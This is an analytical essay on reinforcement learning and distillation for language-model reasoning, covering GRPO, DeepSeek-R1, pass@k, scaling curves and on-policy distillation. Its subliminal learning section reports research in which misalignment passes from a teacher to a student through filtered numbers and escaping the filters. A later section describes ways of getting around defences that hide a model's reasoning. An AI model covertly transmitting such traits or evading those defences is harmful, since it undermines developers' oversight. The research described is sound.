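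If all eight rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 90% for p = 0.25 but only 8% for p = 0.01. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 1,024 prompts from Qwen3-8B, an open model. They estimated that about 54% of groups of eight would be mixed, so nearly half would produce no useful signal.

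### How much of the compute goes into rollouts

A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to learn from it, so generation takes a quarter of the total compute if the model learns once from every rollout. If the software skips training on the 46% of groups that carry no signal, the share rises to 38%.

Generation takes a larger share of the time than of the FLOP because it uses chips less efficiently. If generation uses 10% of the chips' capacity and learning uses 50%, generation takes about 62% of the chip time when the model learns from every rollout. If generation uses only 1%, the figure Sardana and colleagues cite for small batches, it would take 94%. Reinforcement learning can use large batches, which make generation more efficient, but a few very long rollouts can leave many chips idle.

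These shares are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's. Its search used 1,600 network evaluations to produce one training example, whereas a language model can learn from nearly every token it generates.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no worked solutions to imitate. It used simple rules to reward correct final answers and the required format. On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with majority voting.

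The reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. The model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, which takes more tokens and can produce more correct answers. Part of the growth may instead come from GRPO's original formula, which averages over the tokens in each rollout. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth as much penalty per token as one of 1,000 tokens, so the algorithm discourages long failures less than short ones.

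R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek used four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable traces.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
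4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME problems. DeepSeek also trained smaller students on the examples from the third stage, which used large-scale rejection sampling from a teacher that reinforcement learning had already improved. R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to reason at length from its own scored attempts, but not whether the model could have found the same solutions before this training, given enough attempts.

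### New ability or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt. As the number of attempts grew, often to dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more.

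For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate with one attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would still solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Lucky guesses at numerical answers could produce the same pattern, so they read traces for some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most of them. The programming results are also less open to guessing, because a program has to pass tests.

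Training a model on its own correct solutions does not always narrow the range of problems it can solve. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-L on solutions selected by rejection sampling, and it had higher pass@k than the original model at every k they tested, although the lead was usually largest with one attempt.

Longer and more varied training may also change the outcome. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference model that limits how far training may drift. The trained model reliably solved some tasks, particularly logic puzzles, that the starting model failed on every attempt. Gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model was weakest, and were small or negative on mathematics problems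 it already handled well.

This is good evidence against the strongest claim, that reinforcement learning can never add ability. It is weaker evidence of how often reinforcement learning does so in large models. The starting model was small and had itself been distilled from R1, and its failures on unfamiliar puzzles may have been partly due to format. A finite number of attempts also cannot distinguish a solution the model could never write from one it would write once in a million tries. That distinction matters little in practice, because a user would almost never see either solution without the training.

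Dong and colleagues give another reason not to treat the starting model's pass@k as a forecast. They prepared Qwen3-8B for reinforcement learning in different ways, then trained each version on the same problems with the same settings. One preparation was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and a larger model, here Qwen3-32B, gives its probabilities for each next token. The table shows average scores on eight text benchmarks.

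| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.48 | 51.90 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions | 37.75 | 47.48 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 |

On a separate set of problems, the unprepared and distilled models had almost the same pass@64 before reinforcement learning, 80.4% and 80.0%. After reinforcement learning, the distilled model was more than seven points ahead of the unprepared one. The fine-tuned model scored highest before reinforcement learning but lowest after it.

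The researchers suggest that on-policy distillation moves the student closer to the teacher's whole range of likely next tokens, while leaving it uncertain enough to explore. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities across possible next tokens. At words that often mark a turn in the reasoning, it was 0.24 for the fine-tuned student and 1.05 for the distilled one. If a model nearly always continues in the same way, reinforcement learning has few different continuations to choose between. This explanation fits the data, but it remains a hypothesis because the team did not vary the student's uncertainty independently of other factors.

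The advantage was smaller for models that also process images, where on-policy distillation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 63.0 on 20 benchmarks, against 61.7 for reinforcement learning alone. The usual form of on-policy distillation penalises the student mainly for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, while an alternative penalises it mainly for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher rates as likely. For these models, the usual form scored slightly higher before reinforcement learning (60.7 against 60.2), but the alternative scored higher afterwards (64.9 against 63.0).

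The teacher in these experiments was larger than the student and had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the student's final gain may come from the teacher's knowledge. The experiments therefore do not show a model improving entirely by itself.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results change with training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

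R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. With R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1, the model reaches 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. The second tenfold increase adds less than a quarter as much as the first.

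Some choices, such as the loss function and the numerical precision, changed the performance ceiling. Others, including how the algorithm normalises advantages and selects problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. The method that performs best in a short run can therefore have a lower ceiling than others. With a stable method, the early part of a run predicted the rest well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

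The curves show performance on problems similar to those used in training. A ceiling for one model, method and set of problems may not apply to another, and *ProRL* suggests that more varied problems can keep improvement going. But the results suggest that a developer can't assume more rollouts on the same problems will keep improving the model.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed repeated amplification and distillation in *Benign model-free RL* (2017). Under his proposal, a person works on a hard task with the help of many copies of the current model, each handling part of it. Developers then train a new model to do what the person and the copies did together, and the new model helps the person in the next round. Christiano wanted to train models on tasks too hard for one person to judge, while keeping each model's behaviour close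 to what its overseers would endorse.

Ord is more concerned with how fast such a cycle could raise ability. He writes that it could fail if the gains level off quickly, if each successor has to be larger than the last, or if each round takes too long. In October 2025 he added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully for language models, which "should give pause regarding its usefulness".

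Whether that is right depends on what counts as the method. Expert Iteration alternates between producing better-than-usual play and training the network to reproduce it, and Singh and colleagues describe their rejection sampling in the same terms. Sampling many attempts and selecting among them with a verifier amplifies the model, and fine-tuning distils the result. Reinforcement learning does something similar in much smaller steps. Under this broad definition, laboratories were already using the method successfully when Ord wrote, and DeepSeek-R1 is a public example.

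Ord's definition is narrower, because he wants the successor to do without the extra reasoning. R1-Zero does not fit it, because training made the model more reliable in a single attempt but also taught it to write much longer reasoning traces. A test of Ord's proposal would have to hold the successor's token budget at the original level and check whether its accuracy kept rising from round to round.

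The amplifiers also differ. AlphaGo Zero's search improves on the network's choice of move in any position, and the rules of Go determine the winner. Repeated attempts at a mathematics problem help in training only if someone has supplied the answer or a reliable check. AlphaGo Zero also creates new positions every time it plays, while PaLM 2 returned to the same few thousand problems and began to overfit. To train for many more rounds, a language model would need a steady supply of new problems that are checkable, hard enough to teach it something, and easy enough for it to solve occasionally. Formal proofs come closest to meeting this need because they can be checked without a known answer.

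## Experiments on distilling reasoning into smaller models

Small models solve fewer hard problems, so they learn less from their own attempts. Developers therefore often train them using a larger reasoning model as a teacher.

### Three training objectives

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student to predict each token of the teacher's traces. Let y be the token at some position and s the prompt plus everything before that position. The student minimises

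loss = −Σ log π_S(y | s)

where π_S is the student's probability and the sum covers all positions. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so this works even if the teacher belongs to someone else.

The text shows which token the teacher picked, but not that another token was nearly as likely. The second method therefore uses all the teacher's probabilities, π_T. At each position, the student minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

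forward KL = Σ π_T(v) log[π_T(v)/π_S(v)]

This sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Both methods push the student towards the same probabilities on average, but the second has less noise from the teacher's random sampling. Anthony and colleagues found a similar benefit in Hex, where a network became stronger by learning how the search had divided its simulations among moves. However, the second method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and it is simplest if both models use the same vocabulary.

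In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the training algorithm moves its probabilities at every position towards the teacher's. The objective, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write it, is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the positions in each response and over many responses from the student:

reverse KL = Σ π_S(v) log[π_S(v)/π_T(v)]

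Suppose the student has written "x² = 9, so x =". For the next token, the student gives 70% probability to "3", 25% to "±" and 5% to a third token, while the teacher gives them 10%, 85% and 5%. With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 0.70 × log(0.70/0.10) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.85) + 0 = 1.06. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities.

Computing this over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory for long traces, so many developers score only the token the student wrote, using log(π_T/π_S). In the example, "3" gets −1.95 and "±" gets +1.22, so training makes "3" less likely and "±" more likely. The average score over the student's own choices is −1.06, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

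The teacher can process all the student's tokens at once because the text already exists, so it uses chips far more efficiently than when it generates. Scoring still accounts for half the total FLOP when the student has 8 billion parameters and the teacher has 32 billion. Each token then takes about 16 billion FLOP to generate, 64 billion to score and 48 billion to learn from.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most for tokens that the student almost never picks. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives one of them a probability of 0.1% while the teacher gives it 50%. According to the gradients in *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026), forward KL pushes that token up with a strength of 0.499, and reverse KL with only 0.007. Reverse KL is good at removing tokens the teacher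 rejects, but slow to introduce ones the student rarely picks.

### Mistakes and feedback

A student model trained only on a teacher's text learns to continue from points the teacher reached. When the student writes on its own, its first serious mistake leaves it with a context unlike any in its training data, and it may continue badly from there. Researchers call this exposure bias. If the student has a 0.1% chance of such a mistake at each token, it has less than a 1% chance of writing 5,000 tokens without one. The teacher's traces may include corrections, but these correct the teacher's mistakes, which can differ from the student's. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text the student wrote, including what follows the student's own mistakes.

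Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own text, but a verifier gives one result for the whole attempt. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and about 0.29 bits if the student passes 5% of the time. A teacher scores each token, so an attempt of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 scores.

Most of those scores carry little information, because the two models usually agree. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each token contributes to the update early in training. The 1% of tokens with the most negative scores accounted for over 95% of the total contribution. That is still about 50 tokens in a trace of 5,000, and the scores identify them. But a few extreme disagreements can also do damage by suppressing an unusual approach that would have worked.

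The teacher's scores measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong. A verifier gives much less information per attempt, but it checks whether the answer is correct.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It applied no reinforcement learning to these students. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The scores are averages for a single attempt:

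| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The 7B student scored higher on AIME than the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A better reinforcement learning method would have narrowed the gap, but probably not closed it. DAPO, an improved algorithm that another team published in March 2025, brought the same 32B base model to 50% with half as many training steps. DeepSeek also reported that reinforcement learning after distillation improved the students considerably, but left further study of this to others.

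DeepSeek did not publish how much compute it used to train the students. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, two passes through them with a 32B student would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. The version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025 gives 5,000 GPU-hours for creating the examples and 142,000 for the rest of R1's post-training. Pre-training the base model had taken more than 2.6 million GPU-hours. Distillation therefore takes very little compute for a developer who already has R1 or its traces, but far more for one who must first build such a teacher.

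### Qwen3 and Thinking Machines

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text written by a teacher model.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not given |
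| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised pass@64 from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each gain is one problem out of 30, so they are weak evidence that distillation helped the student find solutions it could not otherwise find.

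The 1,800 GPU-hours cover only this last stage, not the earlier distillation, which both models had, or the training of the teacher, which only the distilled model needed. Distillation saved about 16,000 GPU-hours on this student. If the teacher's post-training had taken as many GPU-hours as R1's, the savings from about nine students of this size would have equaled it. Alibaba distilled six smaller models and wanted to release the large ones anyway, so counting all of the teacher's training against the students would also be unfair.

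Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, repeated the comparison in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025). It fine-tuned the 8B Qwen3 base model on 400,000 traces, and the model then scored 60% on AIME 2024. The company extrapolated from the trend and estimated that the model would need about 2 million traces to reach 70%. On-policy distillation raised the score from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps.

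Those steps took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly half of it for the teacher's scoring. Training on 2 million traces would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about nine times as much. If the developer also had to generate the traces, the total would be 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 30 times what those steps took. These figures include the compute to run the teacher but not to train it. The company never trained on 2 million traces, so the figures for that option are extrapolated.

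A second experiment comes closer to isolating the value of per-token feedback. Thinking Machines trained the base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Teacher and student had the same size and starting weights, so the speedup did not come from a larger network's knowledge. But the teacher first had to be trained with reinforcement learning, so a developer who wants only one such model saves no compute by distilling it afterwards.

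### Combining a teacher with rewards

In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, on-policy distillation improved the student quickly, but the student's scores soon levelled off and sometimes fell. Reinforcement learning improved the student more slowly but for longer. Having the student write more attempts per problem did not help distillation much, so chance variation between attempts was probably not the main obstacle. Simply adding the distillation and reinforcement learning losses together still led to a decline late in training.

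They therefore used the teacher to divide the reward among the tokens of each correct rollout. In the group of eight rollouts described for GRPO, every token of a correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73. If the teacher gives one token twice the student's probability and another token half, the new method multiplies their advantages by 2 and 0.5, giving 3.46 and 0.87. It rescales the multipliers so that their geometric mean within the rollout is 1, which keeps the whole reward from shrinking when the teacher gives most of the student's tokens a lower probability than the student does. Wrong rollouts keep their ordinary penalty, because the multipliers would make it heaviest at the tokens whose probability under the teacher is highest relative to the student's.

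With an 8B teacher that had itself been through reinforcement learning, average scores were:

| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.33 | 55.97 | 58.96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.86 | 44.81 | 46.50 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 31.70 | 35.27 | 40.00 |

Another approach changes which of the teacher's scores count. Ko and colleagues ignore the most negative scores early in training, so that the student keeps exploring. Later they cap these scores and concentrate on positions where the student is uncertain. They started from the 1.5B student distilled from R1, which averaged 44.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 47.8%, fine-tuning on a 7B teacher's traces to 51.5%, ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.4% and their method to 57.1%. They report that their method needed up to 12 times fewer training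 attempts than other recent methods, but this comparison excludes the compute used to make the teacher.

The teacher can even be weaker than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, began with a 7B student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and a 1.5B teacher that had reached 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Ordinary on-policy distillation pulled the student down to about 50%, towards the teacher's level. The team then scored each token by how much reinforcement learning had changed the teacher:

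score = log π_T(after) − log π_T(before)

Suppose the teacher's probability for a token had risen from 10% to 30%, and the student already gives it 50%. Ordinary distillation would give the token a score of log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 and make it less likely. The new score is log(0.3/0.1) = +1.10, which makes the token more likely. Training with the new score raised the 7B student to 63.1%.

The same method took Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight A100 chips, or 32 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues compare this with the Polaris project, which reached a similar score by direct reinforcement learning on 32 A100s for at least a week, or more than 5,300 GPU-hours. But the 32 GPU-hours exclude the small teacher's reinforcement learning. Their comparison using the 7B student is fairer. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and then transferring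 the change gave higher accuracy and used less compute than direct reinforcement learning.

### When teacher and student do not match

Small student models often acquire only part of their teacher's ability. Chen and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's improvement from reinforcement learning transferred to its students. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, gained about 26 percentage points on 120 competition problems. After on-policy distillation from the improved teacher, the 0.6B student gained 7.87 points and the 1.7B student gained 13.44. Both gains may include abilities the teacher had before reinforcement learning, so the share of its improvement that transferred may be even smaller.

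Averaged across all eight test sets, the shortfall was 5.49 points for the smaller student and 6.14 for the larger one, so it did not shrink as the student grew. Its size depends heavily on the test.

Chen and colleagues also compared teacher and student on each training problem, giving each eight attempts. For 23% of the training set, the teacher solved the problem at least once but the 0.6B student never did. The student solved another 54% less reliably than the teacher. On-policy distillation is least suited to problems the student never solves, since the teacher then scores only failed attempts. The team used forward KL for those problems and reverse KL for the ones the student sometimes solved, and skipped the rest. This gave the highest average accuracy at all three student sizes they tested, with mixed results on pass@k.

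Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces, and often learned more from shorter and simpler ones. Mixing the two kinds worked better than using either alone. DeepSeek's 1.5B student did learn from long traces, but it had about 800,000 examples and a base model specialised in mathematics, whereas Li and colleagues used the 7,500 training problems of MATH. A small student may need far more examples before long traces help. It may also keep reasoning until it runs out of tokens, without giving an answer.

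However, a smaller model can learn less from short traces that skip steps than from longer ones in which each step is simple. A large model can carry out several steps of algebra in the forward passes for a single line, and its developer may have trained it to leave those steps unwritten to save tokens. A smaller model may be unable to do the same steps without writing them out.

A teacher with a high benchmark score can also be a poor match for reasons unrelated to size. Ko and colleagues tried a second teacher for their 1.5B student, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, which comes from another model family. This teacher averaged 64.5%, some 20 points above the student, yet ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's average from 44.4% to 35.1% and more than halved its score on AIME 2024. The refined method raised the student's average to 47.0%, ten points less than with the first teacher.

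### Results outside the tested subjects

Nearly all these experiments train and test on mathematics, with some programming and science. In the Qwen3 comparison, on-policy distillation added 19 points on AIME 2024 but only 2 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge. The MMLU-Redux score started at 86.4%, which left less room for improvement, but the smaller gain also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning does little for factual questions.

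In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results because the fine-tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. But on tasks that the training examples did not cover well, the models had closed little or none of the gap in ability with ChatGPT. The training examples were ordinary answers without long reasoning, and checked reasoning traces do seem to transfer more broadly. Capable student models can learn general habits from these traces, such as backtracking from a mistake, while weaker ones may copy only the length.

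Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities that the training examples don't cover. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, mixed with ordinary conversations to limit this loss. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model then brought instruction-following back to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%. Distillation can repair some of the losses if the developer has kept a suitable teacher and knows which abilities to check. These include safety training, which fine-tuning on reasoning traces can weaken even as reasoning improves.

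### What exact reasoning adds to visible answers

Companies that hide their models' reasoning usually show a summary of it, which is another kind of compressed trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much more a student learns when it also sees the teacher's exact reasoning. The teacher did programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. Another copy of the same pre-trained student learned from all of these plus the exact reasoning. OpenAI fine-tuned both, then gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning.

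The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and other software. The token budgets use a weighted count of the student's output.

| Stage and token budget | ExploitBench, summaries | ExploitBench, exact | SEC-bench Pro, summaries | SEC-bench Pro, exact |
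|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| Reinforcement learning added, about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning added, about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% | not given | not given |

Even after reinforcement learning, the student trained on exact reasoning scored 8 to 10 points higher at the largest budget than the student that had seen only summaries. With 16,000 tokens, the student that had seen only summaries did better on ExploitBench, plausibly because the other had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the advantage lasted at "higher inference budgets", while OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) specifies that after the extra training it appeared only at the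 largest budget tested.

Reinforcement learning made more difference than the exact traces. The student with summaries and reinforcement learning beat the student with exact traces and no reinforcement learning on both tests, 26.2% to 20.3% and 30.6% to 13.3%. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of risky skills. Its figures support this for students with large budgets, but they also show that students learn a good deal from the visible output alone. The company has a commercial reason to value hidden reasoning, and the study used only one starting student and one training procedure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI plans to test others.

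*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to hiding the text. It argues that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, although a serious imitator would go on to use reinforcement learning. In its experiments, students trained on data easily obtained through ordinary access improved as much as students trained on full hidden traces. One way to use such data is to train a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the answer and the summary. The two studies' results may differ because the tasks were different, or because OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning. Varying the amount of reinforcement learning on the same tasks could settle whether the advantage of exact traces eventually disappears.

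### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that its developer never meant to transfer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't made up solely of numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it in various ways for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

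Harmful behaviour transferred in the same way. The team made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control models. Correct reasoning traces for school mathematics problems also transferred the misalignment, which is more relevant to ordinary distillation.

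The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same or very similar weights. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not transfer the trait to a Qwen model, or vice versa. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training on them, did not transfer it either. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message about owls, since other models would probably have picked it up too.

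A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student now takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step changes its weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The inner product of this change with d is proportional to ‖Jd‖², which cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the two models start from different weights, d has no corresponding meaning in the student and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version, but still only for a single small step, whereas real training takes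 thousands.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the effect to a small number of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences, say for owls or for cats, would have written different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the transfer. Training a single early layer was enough to produce the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

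R1's students were Qwen and Llama models, so on this evidence they were unlikely to acquire R1's traits this way. The risk is greater when a developer repeatedly generates data with a fine-tuned model and trains a fresh copy of the same base model on that data, as in STaR and the later stages of R1 itself. A filter that removes wrong answers or offensive text would not catch the transfer, so the developer would have to test the student's behaviour directly or use a teacher that starts from different weights.

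## What released models and their prices show

A reasoning model's score depends on both its training and how much it writes before answering. To separate the two effects, a researcher would compare the model with the exact version it was before reinforcement learning, at the same token budgets, and repeat the comparison after more training. A company can do this with its own models, but outsiders rarely can, because companies seldom release the starting version and keep most of their training curves secret. Outsiders have to work from benchmark scores, token counts and prices.

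Scores, token counts and prices are all imperfect measures of inference compute. A score alone doesn't show how much the model wrote to get it. A token count shows the length of the answer but not the compute used for each token, since companies rarely disclose the size of their models. A price includes the company's profit as well as its costs.

### Two Claude models compared

One pair of Anthropic models allows a rough version of the ideal test. Ord's October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. Following Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, Ord assumed that Anthropic had trained the newer model from the older one.

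Epoch AI had run Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several reasoning lengths. Ord plotted its scores against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale and found that they lay close to a straight line:

S(n) = a + b log₁₀ n

S is the score with n tokens, and b is the gain from using ten times as many. If the older model scored S₀ with n₀ tokens, and the newer one used up to n₁, the improvement has two parts:

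- gain at fixed length = S(n₀) − S₀
- gain from longer reasoning = S(n₁) − S(n₀)

The results, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 (the hardest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest traces had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so b is about 19 points.

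Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the improvement to training. They measured the training effect by switching off the newer model's reasoning, but even then it wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's. On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the length adds nearly 6 points, as much as the whole gain at fixed length. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

The straight line exaggerates the split on the mock AIME, because scores cannot fall below zero and the true curve must flatten near the bottom. When Ord tried S-shaped curves instead, the gain at fixed length was still much the smaller part of the improvement. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic started from Sonnet 3.6. If it started from a better model, part of the 6 points came from that model, and reinforcement learning contributed even less at fixed length. But if Sonnet 3.6's own post-training had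 already included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the comparison leaves out that contribution.

The percentages are more informative about costs than about what caused the gains. Anthropic paid for the first 6 points on MATH once, but someone has to pay for the other 28 every time the model answers a question. Those 28 points can't be credited to the long traces alone, because they also required the training that taught the model to use them. The older model would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens.

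### The o1 charts

Ord's comparison covers the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines the effect of further reinforcement learning, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. Both plot accuracy on AIME problems against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows the compute used for each answer.

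Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, or 30 percentage points per factor of ten. It rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, or 16.5 points per factor of ten. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, and Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

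The 10,000 figure is rounded up. At 16.5 points per factor of ten, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much compute. A later OpenAI chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increases 10,000-fold, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same 60-point gain. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about whether the slopes hold for other models and tasks.

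Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. This fits his rule, since a factor of three is about half an order of magnitude. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not said how much it used for GPT-5, so this comparison can't test the rule. o3 and GPT-5 may also have benefited from better data or other changes.

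The poor exchange rate did not matter much at first, because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it uses r times as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total training compute by

(1 + 10r)/(1 + r)

For r = 0.01, this factor is 1.09. By Ord's rule, 9% more training compute then gives the same improvement as tripling the length of every answer. For r = 1, the factor is 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had already reached r = 1. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close but had not yet reached it.

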